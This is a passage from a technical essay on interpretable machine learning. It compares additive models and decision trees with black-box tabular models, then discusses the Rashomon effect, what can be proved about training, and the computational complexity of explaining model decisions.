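CALM used about 7 conditional interactions on average and added about 8 curves to the GAM. The EBM had about 15 pairs, and NODE-GA2M, a GA2M built from decision trees that train like a neural network, had 89 in regression and 98 in classification. NODE-GA2M was no more accurate overall than the EBM, so its extra heat maps would be hard to justify to a reader, although a five-minute training limit may have reduced its accuracy.

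The comparison with the EBM is less informative than it looks, because the researchers fixed the EBM's number of feature pairs at 90 percent of the number of features, rounded up. An EBM with half as many pairs might have been almost as accurate. CALM selects the number of pairs automatically, which made it less accurate on a power-plant dataset. It kept no interactions there and so remained a GAM, with an error of 3.65, compared with 3.39 for the EBM with four pairs.

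Developers can make CALM more accurate by allowing deeper trees. On the bicycle data, one level closed 43 percent of the gap between the GAM and XGBoost, two levels 62 percent, three 71 percent and six 85 percent. But each level can double the number of curves for a feature. According to the paper itself, a reader can get answers at a glance from two curves but no longer from eight.

### Larger benchmarks

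In a 2026 benchmark, Billa and colleagues tuned each method with up to 50 trials on each of 137 regression and 79 classification datasets. In regression, the EBM had the best average rank, followed by symbolic regression, a GAM made of neural networks, and regression on powers and products of features. Ordinary linear models and single decision trees were in the bottom group. The EBM's lead over symbolic regression disappeared in a test that compared scores instead of ranks.

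In classification, the EBM performed slightly better than the other methods, naive Bayes performed clearly worse, and the rest overlapped too much to rank consistently. Billa and colleagues could partly predict which method would do better on a regression dataset from the dataset's properties, but not on a classification dataset.

The benchmark also included tests on data with a different distribution of outcomes from the training data. For regression, the models were trained without one quarter of the range of outcomes and then tested on that quarter. The EBM, symbolic regression and the neural GAM still performed best, while decision trees and the regression on powers and products did worse relative to the other methods. However, the benchmark includes no black-box models, so it can't measure how much accuracy people give up by choosing a readable model.

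Krishnamoorthy did include tuned boosted trees, and the EBM performed about as well as they did. On 24 real classification datasets, the EBM ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 90.8 percent of the time, the same as XGBoost. LightGBM, another library for boosted trees, reached 90.9 percent. Each model's score varied between datasets by far more than this 0.1-point difference.

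*TabArena* (2025), a public benchmark with 51 datasets, gives a less favourable result. It rates methods by Elo, the system used in chess, in which a difference of 400 points means the stronger player should win ten times as often as the weaker one. In June 2025, a tuned EBM had 1,236 points and a tuned LightGBM 1,450. At that difference, the EBM should beat LightGBM on about 23 percent of datasets. Combining several versions of each model raised the scores to 1,292 and 1,532 but did not close the gap.

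Elo measures how often a method wins but not by how much. *TabArena* also reports that the best method on each dataset had, on average, 15.0 percent lower error than the tuned EBM and 9.0 percent lower error than the tuned LightGBM. The difference from Krishnamoorthy's result may come from the datasets, since *TabArena* includes regression tasks and nearly half of its datasets have more than 10,000 examples.

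The strongest competitors are now tabular foundation models, which are large neural networks trained in advance on many artificial datasets. Given a new dataset, they use its labelled examples as context and make predictions without further training. According to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a version of the TabPFN-3.5 model led the *TabArena* ranking in September 2026. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reported that its foundation model ranked eleventh of 99 entries in November, 115 points above the older model it builds on.

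Elo scores from 2025 and 2026 aren't directly comparable, because the pool of competitors has changed. Still, the best black boxes have improved a great deal since 2025, so the accuracy gap between a GAM and the best available model today is probably larger than the gap between a GAM and boosted trees. The foundation models are still not readable. To make a prediction, the one by Cheng and colleagues passes the training examples through several other stages and then a 12-layer network.

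### The Rashomon argument

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that many problems don't require giving up any accuracy. Her argument starts from the statistician Leo Breiman's 2001 observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect. Breiman nevertheless believed that accurate models generally have to be complex.

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), by Lesia Semenova, Rudin and Ronald Parr, argues that the Rashomon effect makes a loss of accuracy less likely. What they call the Rashomon set is the collection of models whose error is close to the lowest. A large Rashomon set can contain a complex model and everything in a wide neighbourhood around it. Simple functions can often approximate complex ones. For example, a polynomial of lower degree may lie close to one of high degree. If the neighbourhood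 is wide enough to include such a simpler function, that function is also in the set and therefore about as accurate.

Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that the set is often large because noise in the outcomes makes complex models generalize badly. Developers then have to choose from a simpler class of models, and a larger share of that class performs about equally well. The argument holds only if there is enough noise and the simpler class approximates the complex one well enough.

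In the lift–balcony model, the relative loss of accuracy from leaving out the interaction depends on the noise. If lifts and balconies are independent and each occurs in half of all flats, the best additive model, which has no interaction, leaves a variance of 0.5625 in the true function unexplained. If actual sale prices also scatter around the true function with a variance of 20, the best possible model has a mean squared error of 20, and the additive model has 20.56, less than 3 percent more. If the scatter has a variance of only 0.5, the errors are 0.5 and 1.06, so leaving out the interaction more than doubles the error. With a tolerance of 5 percent, the additive model belongs to the Rashomon set only in the noisier case.

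Rudin's team used noisy data to predict fires and explosions in New York's manholes, drawing on trouble tickets and on electrical records going back to the 1880s. Boosting and support vector machines did no better than logistic regression. Engineers could also discuss the logistic regression model and find faults in the data, which improved accuracy. Rudin considers sparse generalized additive models and small optimized decision trees sufficient for most other noisy problems.

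Rudin thinks Breiman saw a conflict partly because his simple models were linear regressions and greedily trained trees. Billa and colleagues' regression results support the distinction between linear models and GAMs, but give less support to the claim about trees, because the optimized trees in the benchmark were slightly less accurate than the greedy ones.

### Where the argument stops

Rudin does not expect the argument to hold to the same extent for problems with little noise, such as recognizing a chair in a photograph. But simple models can also do poorly on tabular data when interactions are strong. On the bicycle data, the GAM's error was two and a half times that of XGBoost. Bicycle rentals do contain noise, but the difference between working days and days off is large enough to be clear despite it. The accuracy a simple model loses depends on how strong the interactions are compared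 with the noise, and the type of data is only a rough guide to this.

Three artificial examples in the CALM paper show which interactions each kind of model can handle. They contain no noise, so the Rashomon argument does not apply to them. The numbers are the share of variance explained:

| Interaction | GAM | EBM with pairs | CALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature decides which curve applies to another | 73% | 98% | 99% |
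| Two features decide which curve applies to a third | 48% | 71% | 99% |
| A function of one feature multiplied by a function of another | 53% | 97% | 96% |

The examples are well suited to CALM. There are also interactions that none of these models can learn. In one of Krishnamoorthy's artificial datasets, the answer depends on parity (whether a count is odd or even) in groups of three features. All six methods, including the boosted trees, did hardly better than guessing, so choosing a black box would not have helped.

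Rudin writes that very sparse models perform about as well as black boxes on most noisy tabular problems, yet in *TabArena* the EBM usually lost to LightGBM. A small but regular loss is compatible with the Rashomon argument, which is only that a simpler model exists within some tolerance of the best model's accuracy. Whether a few percent more error is acceptable depends on the decision at stake. The simpler model may also still be complex, and an EBM with thousands of table cells is far from Rudin's standard of a model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper.

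### Equally accurate models with different curves

A large Rashomon set makes it easier to find a readable model but makes that model's parts less trustworthy as a description of the data. The CALM paper notes that equally accurate models can differ in their effects and interactions, and this applies to additive models too.

Suppose that the true price is 2a + b plus noise with a variance of 20, and that flats have both a lift and a balcony or neither in 90 percent of cases, with the rest divided equally. These three additive models are almost equally accurate:

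| Model | Value of a lift | Value of a balcony | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a + b | 2 | 1 | 20.0 |
| 3a | 3 | 0 | 20.1 |
| 3b | 0 | 3 | 20.4 |

With data on a few hundred flats, a developer could easily end up with any of the three models. Someone who reads the third model correctly will learn that it ignores lifts, and may wrongly conclude that buyers ignore them too. Purification can't prevent this, because it determines how to divide one function into parts, and the three models are different functions.

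The fitting method can also change the curves. Splines produce smooth curves, while boosted trees produce steps that follow sharp changes. If the risk of a disease jumps at age 65, a GAM built from boosted trees can show the jump, while a spline may turn it into a gentle slope. When few patients are close to that age, the two models can be almost equally accurate, but a doctor would draw different conclusions from them.

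To measure how much their models change when the data change slightly, CALM's developers trained each model five times, each time on a different four fifths of the data. For 71 percent of the 376 features, either all five versions left the feature's curve unsplit or all five split it using the same other features. Many of these may be unsplit features, because an average CALM adds about 8 curves to a dataset with about 16 features and so leaves roughly half of the features or more unsplit. Consistency on actual interactions could therefore be considerably lower.

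Breiman cited this kind of disagreement to criticize statisticians who read their models as accounts of nature, since two models could fit the same data well but support different conclusions. Rudin accepts the point and recommends studying causes with methods that don't rely on a single model. A GAM's curves still show exactly how that GAM makes its predictions, which is what a bank needs when it checks its own lending model, but they are weaker evidence about the borrowers.

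A developer can reduce this uncertainty by looking at many good models instead of one. Rudin reports that researchers can now list all the good sparse decision trees for a dataset and describe the Rashomon sets of some other model classes. If every good model gives balconies a positive value, that is stronger evidence of the effect than a single curve. In the example above, the values range from 0 to 3, and only data on more flats with just one of the two amenities would narrow that range.

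## What can be proved about how a model is trained?

Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model or support vector machine reaches the best possible solution, and usually that there is only one. The usual way of growing decision trees has no such guarantee, although newer algorithms can prove that a small tree is the best possible. Researchers can prove little about how neural networks train in practice, although they can now predict much of it.

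Such results turn algorithmic transparency in Lipton's sense into four questions with definite answers: whether training converges (settles on a solution), whether that solution is the best one by the measure that training uses, whether it is the only one, and whether it changes little when the data change little. The table covers all but the last, which depends more on the data.

| Model | Does training reach the best solution? | Is there only one? |
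|---|---|---|
| Least squares | Yes | Only if no feature is a linear combination of the others |
| Ridge regression | Yes | Yes |
| Logistic regression | Yes, unless a linear rule separates the classes perfectly | Same condition as for least squares |
| Support vector machine | Yes | Yes for the weights, and nearly always for the threshold |
| Greedy decision tree | No guarantee | Several trees may tie |
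| Optimal decision tree | Yes, if the search finishes | Several trees may tie |
| Neural network | No general guarantee | No |

### A duplicated feature

Least squares has a convex error surface, which means that a straight line between any two points on the surface never runs below it. Any local minimum is therefore a global minimum, though more than one set of parameters can reach that lowest error.

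Suppose that y = 2x in every example, and that the dataset contains x twice by mistake. The model predicts w₁x + w₂x, which is (w₁ + w₂)x, so every pair of weights that adds up to 2 fits perfectly. The error is therefore zero along a whole line of weight pairs, including (2, 0), (1, 1) and (5, −3). A reader would conclude that the second feature doesn't matter if shown (2, 0), but that it lowers the outcome if shown (5, −3).

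When features are redundant, several sets of weights can have the lowest training error, but they all make the same predictions on the training examples. The 2026 paper applies a short proof of this from *Regression Adjustment for Ratios of Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* to all least-squares problems with redundant features. The extra error of any set of weights, compared with a best set, equals the average squared difference between their predictions. If both sets are best, there is no extra error, so this difference must be zero.

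The three models no longer agree when the two copies differ. If someone enters x = 100 in one column but mistakenly leaves the other at 0, the models predict 200, 100 and 500. Data without such errors can't show which of the three to prefer.

### What a ridge penalty decides

Ridge regression adds a penalty λ(w₁² + w₂²) to the squared error, where the developer chooses λ. The squared weights add up to 2 for (1, 1), 4 for (2, 0) and 34 for (5, −3), so a small penalty gives weights very close to (1, 1). If the squared values of x add up to 100 and λ is 1, each weight is 0.995.

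The solution is always unique because the penalty is strictly convex. It curves upwards in every direction, so there can be no flat region of equally good solutions at the minimum. Burges and Crisp point out in *Uniqueness of the SVM Solution* that the same reasoning applies to any training objective that adds a strictly convex function to a convex one.

The data don't determine how to divide the effect between the two copies. The weights are 1 and 1 because the penalty favours equal shares, and even that depends on the units. According to the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), ridge regression gives different results when someone rescales a feature. If x is the size of a flat in square metres and the second copy is in square feet, the second copy gets about 99 percent of the effect, because it needs a smaller weight to change the prediction by the same amount. Developers usually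 standardize the features first, which restores the equal shares here.

The lasso penalizes absolute values instead of squares, so it gives the weights (2, 0) and (1, 1) the same penalty, since both add up to 2. According to *Ridge Regression and Provable Deterministic Ridge Leverage Score Sampling* (2018), the results of ridge regression vary less than those of methods that select a subset of features, but ridge regression can leave many small non-zero weights, which make a large model hard to interpret.

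### Unique but unstable

A unique solution can still change a great deal when the data hardly change. Suppose that the second feature is almost a copy of the first:

| Example | x₁ | x₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.01 | 6.01 |

Least squares has exactly one solution here, the weights 1 and 1. Raising the last outcome by 0.3 percent, from 6.01 to 6.03, changes the only solution to −1 and 3, which reverses the sign of the first weight. With a ridge penalty of λ = 0.01, the weights for the changed data are 1.00 and 1.01.

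This weakens Lipton's case for caring about uniqueness, which rested on systems that retrain themselves. The operator of such a system needs to know that next month's model will resemble this month's, and a proof of uniqueness doesn't establish that. In the example, both models predict 20 when the two features equal 10. An operator who checks only typical predictions would therefore see no change, while someone who reads the weights would think the world had changed drastically.

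### Convex classifiers

Logistic regression also has a convex error surface, but the surface sometimes has no lowest point. Suppose a model with a single weight w and no constant is trained on two flats, one with x = 1 that sold within a month and one with x = −1 that didn't. The usual training error is 2 × log(1 + e^(−w)), which is 0.63 for a weight of 1, 0.013 for a weight of 5 and 0.0001 for a weight of 10. A larger weight always lowers the error, so training would never finish.

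The same happens whenever a linear rule separates the two classes perfectly. That is unlikely for the estate agency's five-feature model, but almost certain for the version with 3,000 terms if the agency has only 2,000 flats to train it on. In practice, the size of the weights depends on when the software stops. Their proportions are more meaningful. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) mentions the known result that the direction of the weights settles under gradient descent, a method that repeatedly moves the parameters a small step downhill. The boundary between the classes approaches the one with the widest margin to the nearest examples. A ridge penalty solves the problem completely, because the penalty on very large weights outweighs any improvement in fit.

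The training objective of a support vector machine favors a wide margin from the start. It combines the size of the weights with a penalty, C, for examples on the wrong side of the margin. Burges and Crisp show that every solution is a global optimum and that all solutions share the same weights, differing at most in the threshold, the constant b in the score.

Burges and Crisp's smallest example has one training case at 1 and one of the opposite class at −1. If C is at least 0.5, the solution is unique, with the boundary at 0. If C is 0.25, the weight is 0.5 but b can be anything from −0.5 to 0.5, so the boundary can lie anywhere between the two cases. The model could then assign a new case at 0.3 to either class. Burges and Crisp consider the lack of a unique solution the exception. When all errors carry the same penalty, for instance, it can happen only if the two classes contribute the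 same number of support vectors, the stored examples that determine the boundary.

As with the duplicated feature, a support vector machine's formula can vary even when its predictions are proved to be unique. Burges and Crisp note that different coefficients for the stored examples may produce the same weights. If two stored flats are identical, for example, their combined influence may be divided between them in many ways.

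### Greedy and optimal trees

Finding the best decision tree is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. With 100 yes-or-no features and five levels of splits, a full search may face up to 200⁵ subproblems, or 320 billion. A greedy algorithm makes at most 31 splits and compares at most 100 features for each. It is much faster, but the developer can't tell how far the result is from the best tree, which *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Lin, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) treats as the central problem.

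A decision tree built by a greedy algorithm can be far less accurate than the best tree of the same depth. Suppose that flats sell quickly if they have a lift or a balcony but not both, and that all four combinations are equally common. A tree with two levels can predict this perfectly. But neither feature is useful on its own, so a greedy algorithm splits first on a third feature that happens to match the outcome in 55 percent of cases, such as whether the house number is even. The one remaining level can't combine lift and balcony, so the finished tree is right only 55 percent of the time.

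*Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any depth limit there are data on which greedy training does hardly better than guessing, while its own method is almost always right. The gap is smaller on real data. The paper cites comparisons in which optimal trees were 1 to 2 percentage points more accurate than greedy ones on average, and up to 10 points more accurate on some datasets.

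GOSDT, the algorithm by Lin and colleagues, avoids most of the search by proving that large groups of trees can't beat the best one found so far. It minimizes the error rate plus a penalty for each end point. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 and the best tree so far has 10 percent errors and four end points, for a score of 0.14. The algorithm then considers a partial tree with one finished end point that misclassifies 12 percent of all examples. The rest of the tree needs at least two more end points, so no completion can score below 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.15, and the algorithm discards them all without building any. When no candidates are left to check, the best tree found is proved optimal. If the developer stops the search earlier, the remaining bounds still show how much better an undiscovered tree could be at most.

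An optimal tree can be much easier to read than a greedy one. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, by Rudin and colleagues, shows a greedy tree with 16 end points and a GOSDT tree with nine for the same small dataset. In 2021, solvers for optimal trees could handle thousands of examples and tens of yes-or-no features in about ten minutes.

Babbar and colleagues have since found that greedy choices are most harmful near the top of a tree. Their algorithm, SPLIT, searches the upper levels thoroughly while assuming greedy splits below, then improves the lower parts separately. On bicycle rental data, it took about 10 seconds where GOSDT took about 1,000, with almost the same result. Unlike GOSDT, it does not certify that no better tree exists, but they prove that it never does worse than a comparable greedy method on the training objective.

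GOSDT's certificate covers only that objective, for the given training examples, penalty per end point and candidate cut-off points. Lin and colleagues constructed a dataset on which a common shortcut for choosing cut-offs lowered the best achievable accuracy from 93.5 to 92.2 percent. The solvers still correctly certified the worse tree as optimal for the reduced set of cut-offs. GOSDT's trees could therefore do slightly worse than greedy ones on new data, as they did in the benchmark by Billa and colleagues.

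The certificate also does not make a tree unique. On the bicycle data, Babbar and colleagues found at least 370 trees that scored within 0.01 of the best. Some trees look different but make identical predictions, because the same questions can come in a different order. According to *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence* (2026), finding the smallest tree that makes exactly the same predictions as a given one is NP-hard, though feasible for small trees.

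### Neural networks

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers proved that training converges for networks with extremely wide layers. With the usual scaling of the starting weights, each weight barely changes during training, but together these changes have a large effect on the output. The network then behaves like a model that is linear in its parameters, so fitting it by least squares is a convex problem.

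Simon and colleagues treat this as an idealized case that leaves out something essential, because the network's internal representations barely change during training, whereas ordinary networks learn new ones. They do cite evidence that fine-tuning language models, a short additional round of training, comes close to the idealized case. They also reproduce an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate one with three. When the researchers scaled the larger network's output down, its error fell, and its weights grew and lined up with those of the smaller network. When they scaled the output up, the error also fell, but the weights hardly moved, so someone looking for the three original units in the weights would have had a chance of finding them only in the first case.

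More recent theory deals with networks closer to those in use. It starts from a failure of the classical proofs about the learning rate, which sets the size of each step in gradient descent. On a simple bowl-shaped loss with curvature S, a step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηS. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a curvature of 150, the factor is −0.5, so training jumps back and forth across the bottom but gets closer each time. With a curvature of 210, the factor is −1.1, and every jump is larger than the last. Classical proofs therefore assume that the curvature stays below 2/η, which is 200 at this learning rate.

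Real networks violate this assumption. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) shows a typical run, in which an image classifier trained with a learning rate of 0.01 reached a curvature of 200 after about 2,900 steps. The weights began to swing back and forth and the error rose, as the simple bowl would suggest. Then the curvature fell below 200 by itself, the swings died down, and the cycle began again. In the long term, the error kept falling. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

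An earlier analysis had explained why training recovers. On a surface that isn't a perfect bowl, the swings push the weights towards flatter regions. Cohen and colleagues used this to derive an equation for the path of the weights with the swings averaged out. It accurately predicted the long-term course of training for several kinds of practical networks, and the error falls steadily along the averaged path. This is an advance on what Lipton could report in 2016. But the derivation is informal, and it covers only training that uses all the examples at every step, while developers normally use small random batches.

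Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, trained three small image classifiers with large random batches, using ten variants of gradient descent and a wide range of learning rates. After they adjusted for the effective size of the steps, all the variants produced nearly the same curves of error and curvature until close to the edge of stability, where the choice of variant began to matter. This suggests that much of what happens in training depends on the network and the data rather than on the details of the algorithm, at least for small networks and one dataset.

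Proofs cover far less. Gan (2026) proves in *Product-Stability* that gradient descent can converge at the edge of stability for a broad class of error functions, but only for models whose output depends on the product of two numbers. Simon and colleagues are optimistic about a future theory, but they expect it to predict average behaviour and coarse statistics more than to give worst-case guarantees. They also list open problems, including why the curvature rises.

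A network's weights are not unique, because its hidden units are interchangeable. The function it learns may be less arbitrary. Simon and colleagues describe image generators with quite different architectures that produced nearly identical images from the same random input. If this holds widely, the data largely determine a network's predictions but not its weights, as in the model with the duplicated feature.

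### The support vector machine passes and the greedy tree fails

If algorithmic transparency means that training provably reaches the best solution, support vector machines are transparent and greedily grown decision trees are not. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues give the opposite ratings because they ask whether people can analyse the finished model.

The steps of greedy tree training are easier to understand than the optimization behind a support vector machine, which few people could follow. Anyone can train a tree on paper by counting how many flats fall on each side of a cut-off, and with a fixed rule for ties, the same data always gives the same tree. But Lipton's example concerns what can be proved about the result of training, and little can be proved about a greedily trained tree.

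The conflict goes beyond these two models, because the limits that make a model readable also tend to make it hard to train. Least squares is easy to solve, but if a developer allows at most ten non-zero weights, training requires a search through combinations of features, and the problem is no longer convex. *Scalable First-order Method for Certifying Optimal k-Sparse GLMs* (2025) uses the same kind of bounds as GOSDT for this search. Its method certified the best sparse model for three of four large datasets within two minutes and for the fourth within ten, while commercial solvers took much longer or ran out of time after half an hour. Billa and colleagues call the extra training time for sparse models an "interpretability tax". That extra time has fallen a great deal, so developers of small models now have less reason to accept a greedy result.

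### Does a guarantee help anyone understand the model?

A greedy algorithm sometimes happens to find the optimal tree. The result is then identical to GOSDT's tree, and so equally easy to read. GOSDT's certificate adds only that no other tree would have scored better.

That fact can still be useful to a reader. An unnecessary split in a greedy tree may look like a discovery about the housing market when it only corrects a bad split further up. In a certified tree, every split reduces the training error by at least the penalty for adding it. Guarantees also help find faults. If a least-squares model has a strange weight, the cause must lie in the data, the features or the objective, since the training can't have gone wrong (apart from numerical errors). With a neural network, an unlucky starting point could also be the cause. An auditor who has the data can also retrain a support vector machine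 to check that a company uses the model it describes, which is much harder with a network unless the company has recorded every random choice.

None of this explains a particular prediction. A proof that a bank's model was the unique optimum does not explain to an applicant why the bank refused a loan. A reader can also draw the wrong conclusion from an optimal model. The flu model without age is the unique least-squares solution for its data, but it gives vaccination a weight of +4 percentage points.

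## What can mathematical analysis find out about a trained model?

A computer can quickly answer some precise questions about a trained model, but others could take longer than the age of the universe if the model is large. Which questions are easy depends on the type of model. Even linear models and decision trees, the standard examples of transparent models, each have a question that is hard to answer.

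In its analysis sense, algorithmic transparency requires a model to be "fully explorable" by mathematical analysis. Fixed questions about a model's decisions offer a test of this. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares types of models by how much computation it takes to answer such questions, which it calls explainability queries.

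### Three queries

Suppose that an estate agency advertises a flat as "premium" if

5a + 3b + 2c + d ≥ 6

where a, b, c and d are 1 if the flat has a lift, a balcony, a parking space and a cellar, respectively, and 0 if not. A flat with all four scores 11 and gets a yes.

The *minimum change required* is the smallest number of features that must change to reverse the decision. Without the lift, the flat scores 6 and the decision is still yes. Without the lift and the balcony, it scores 3 and the decision becomes no, so the minimum change required is two.

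A *minimum sufficient reason* is a smallest set of features whose values guarantee the decision, whatever the values of the others. The lift and the balcony together contribute 8 points, so they are sufficient. No single feature reaches 6, so no smaller set is sufficient. The lift with either the parking space or the cellar would also be sufficient.

*Counting completions* means counting how many inputs get a yes when some features have fixed values and the rest can vary. If nothing is fixed, 8 of the 16 possible flats get a yes, made up of 7 of the 8 with a lift and 1 of the 8 without.

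Going through the 16 flats also shows that the balcony, the parking space and the cellar are interchangeable, which is not obvious from their weights of 3, 2 and 1. A flat with a lift needs at least one of them, and a flat without a lift needs all three. The formula 2a + b + c + d ≥ 3 therefore gives exactly the same decisions.

### Sorting and counting

To find a smallest sufficient reason for the flat with all four amenities, a computer can sort the weights from largest to smallest and add them up until the total reaches at least 6, which happens at 5 + 3 = 8. No pair of features can guarantee a higher score than the pair with the largest weights, so if that pair failed, every other pair would fail too. To find the minimum change, the computer removes amenities in the same order until the score drops below 6. For other flats, it sorts the features by how far changing each one would move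 the score against the decision. For a model with 60 features, the computer only has to sort 60 numbers.

Counting has no such shortcut, because the decision about a flat depends on which weights are added together. Sixty yes-or-no features allow about 10¹⁸ combinations, and a computer that checked a billion of them per second would take more than 36 years. Barceló and colleagues prove that this problem is as hard as the well-known hard problem of counting the ways to fill a knapsack without exceeding a weight limit.

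In practice, counting for a linear model is often easier than this suggests. If the weights are small whole numbers, a computer can keep a table of how many combinations give each total score and update it one feature at a time. For the premium model, the table has 12 entries, for scores from 0 to 11, and the entries for scores of 6 or more add up to 8. With 60 features and weights of up to 100, the table has at most 6,001 entries and takes about 360,000 additions. It becomes too large only when the weights have many digits. Even then, a computer can efficiently approximate the count to any desired accuracy, as Barceló and colleagues note. Neither method works for neural networks in general.

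### Trees, linear models and neural networks

Computer scientists sort problems into complexity classes:

- *Polynomial time* contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size.
- *NP* contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, although finding one may take a very long search.
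- The *second level of the polynomial hierarchy* contains problems for which even checking a proposed solution may take such a search.
- *#P* contains the problems of counting solutions that a computer can check quickly.

A problem is complete for a class if it is among the hardest in that class. The class coNP is the counterpart of NP, containing problems for which a computer can quickly check a counterexample when the answer is "no". The results below assume that the complete problems of these harder classes have no polynomial-time solution, as nearly all computer scientists believe.

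Barceló and colleagues studied neural networks, linear classifiers such as the premium model, and decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that their branches can merge again. Their results hold for yes-or-no features:

| Query | Decision trees and diagrams | Linear classifiers | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
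| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Complete for the second level |
| Checking whether a given set is sufficient | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Counting is easy for a tree because each end point covers a known share of the inputs. The premium model can be written as a tree that tests for the lift, balcony, parking space and cellar in that order and stops as soon as the decision is certain. Four of its end points give a yes, and they cover 4, 2, 1 and 1 flats. But converting a linear model into a tree does not always help, because the tree can be far larger than the formula. In a simple majority vote of 61 features, no decision is certain until 31 of them agree, so the tree has more than two billion end points.

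Finding a smallest sufficient reason is harder for a tree. The path a flat takes through the tree is a sufficient reason for the decision, but often not a smallest one. For example, a flat with only a lift and a cellar goes through all four questions, yet the lift and the cellar alone guarantee a yes. A computer can easily confirm this by checking that every end point compatible with both features is a yes, but the number of feature sets to check grows exponentially with the number of features.

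A computer can shorten the path by removing one feature at a time, as long as the rest remain sufficient. This takes only polynomial time for a tree, but the result depends on the order of removal. For the flat with all four amenities, removing the lift first leaves the balcony, parking space and cellar. None of these can then be removed, so the reason has three features instead of two.

Neural networks are at least as hard to analyze as the other models on every query, and usually harder. Counting is easier for trees than for linear classifiers, but finding smallest reasons is harder. If "fully explorable" meant that every query is easy, neither trees nor linear classifiers would qualify, although Barredo Arrieta and colleagues consider both transparent.

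The queries also bear on the dispute about support vector machines. With a linear kernel, a support vector machine's score is a weighted sum of the features, so the queries are as easy to answer as they are for logistic regression. There seems to be little reason to call one model algorithmically transparent in the analysis sense but not the other.

Barceló and colleagues also compared shallow and deep networks. Ordinary complexity classes don't distinguish them, because the queries are already hard for networks with a few layers. Using a finer classification and limiting the number of digits in the weights, they prove that finding the minimum change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. The proof relies on an additional unproved assumption and applies only to depths that are far apart, so it doesn't show that adding one layer makes a network harder to analyse.

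### Explaining one decision or the whole model

In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) ask the same kinds of questions about a model as a whole. A *global sufficient reason* is a set of features whose values determine the decision for every possible input. The premium model needs all four features, because each one can change the decision for some flat. For example, adding a cellar to a flat with only a lift changes the decision from no to yes.

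A model provably has only one minimal global reason, the set of all features that can affect some decision, while a single decision can have exponentially many minimal reasons. Because the global reason is unique, a computer can find it by removing unneeded features in any order. This takes polynomial time for a tree, so the global problem is easier for trees than the problem for a single decision. It is also easier for neural networks, where the complexity falls from the second level of the polynomial hierarchy to coNP.

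For linear classifiers, the global question is instead the harder one. It is coNP-complete, while the question about a single decision only requires sorting. Suppose the agency gives half a point for a bicycle room. This could change a decision only if the other amenities added up to at least 5.5 but less than 6, and they always add up to a whole number. The bicycle room therefore never changes a decision, even though a count of non-zero weights would include it. With 60 weights of many digits, a computer may have to search a huge number of combinations to find out whether any of them is irrelevant in this way.

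A sufficient reason can be long because it allows no exceptions. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) study reasons that only have to hold with a certain probability. If all 16 flats are equally common, 87.5 percent of those with a lift get a yes, so the lift alone is enough if the required probability is 85 percent.

These shorter reasons can be harder to find, because knowing more about an input can make its decision less certain. For the flat with only a lift and a cellar, the decision has a probability of 87.5 percent if we know about the lift. If we also know that the flat lacks a balcony, the probability falls to 75 percent. Even for a tree, it is NP-hard to explain one decision with a reason from which no feature can be removed. But on average over all inputs, knowing more features never lowers the probability. The global version of the problem can therefore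 be solved in polynomial time for trees, and for any model if the probabilities come from a fixed dataset.

All these guarantees also cover flats that may not exist. If every building with a lift also has parking, a lift is enough for a yes in practice, but the queries above would still require a second amenity. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) proves that restricting a query to realistic inputs can make even a decision tree NP-hard to explain. In the paper's example, a tree distinguishes images of the digits 0 and 1, and a neural network classifies images as realistic or not, so the computer has to analyse both.

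### Additive models

A GAM that makes yes-or-no decisions works like the premium model, except that a curve determines how much each feature contributes. A computer can again find a smallest sufficient reason by sorting, but it first has to find the lowest and highest points of each curve, because these determine how far a feature could move the score against the decision.

*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that how hard an additive model is to explain depends on the type of input. If each feature has only a few possible values, a computer can try them all, so finding smallest sufficient reasons and minimum changes takes polynomial time, whatever kind of model produced each feature's curve. With continuous features, both problems remain easy for splines, whose extreme points can be calculated from their formulas, but are hard when the curves come from neural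 networks. Even a network with a single input can produce a very jagged curve, because each additional layer can double the number of bends.

The paper also lists explainable boosting machines among the hard cases for continuous features. This is difficult to reconcile with their structure, because the trees for each feature merge into a single step-shaped curve whose lowest point is easy to find. *Additive Models Explained* recommends reducing each continuous feature to a short list of values, which it describes as a standard step in building many GAMs.

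The difficulty of an analysis also depends on the model's task. SHAP, a popular method that divides a prediction among the features, is easy to compute for a GAM that predicts prices if its curves are splines or its features have few possible values. Each feature's share is the value of its curve minus the curve's average. For a GAM that makes yes-or-no decisions, the same calculation is #P-complete, because the final threshold means the output is no longer a simple sum of the curves. Rounding the model's coefficients makes the calculation manageable if the features have few possible values.

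Feature interactions remove much of this advantage. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) study additive models whose terms are neural networks. They prove that allowing interactions between some fixed number of features makes smallest sufficient reasons as hard to find as in an unrestricted network.

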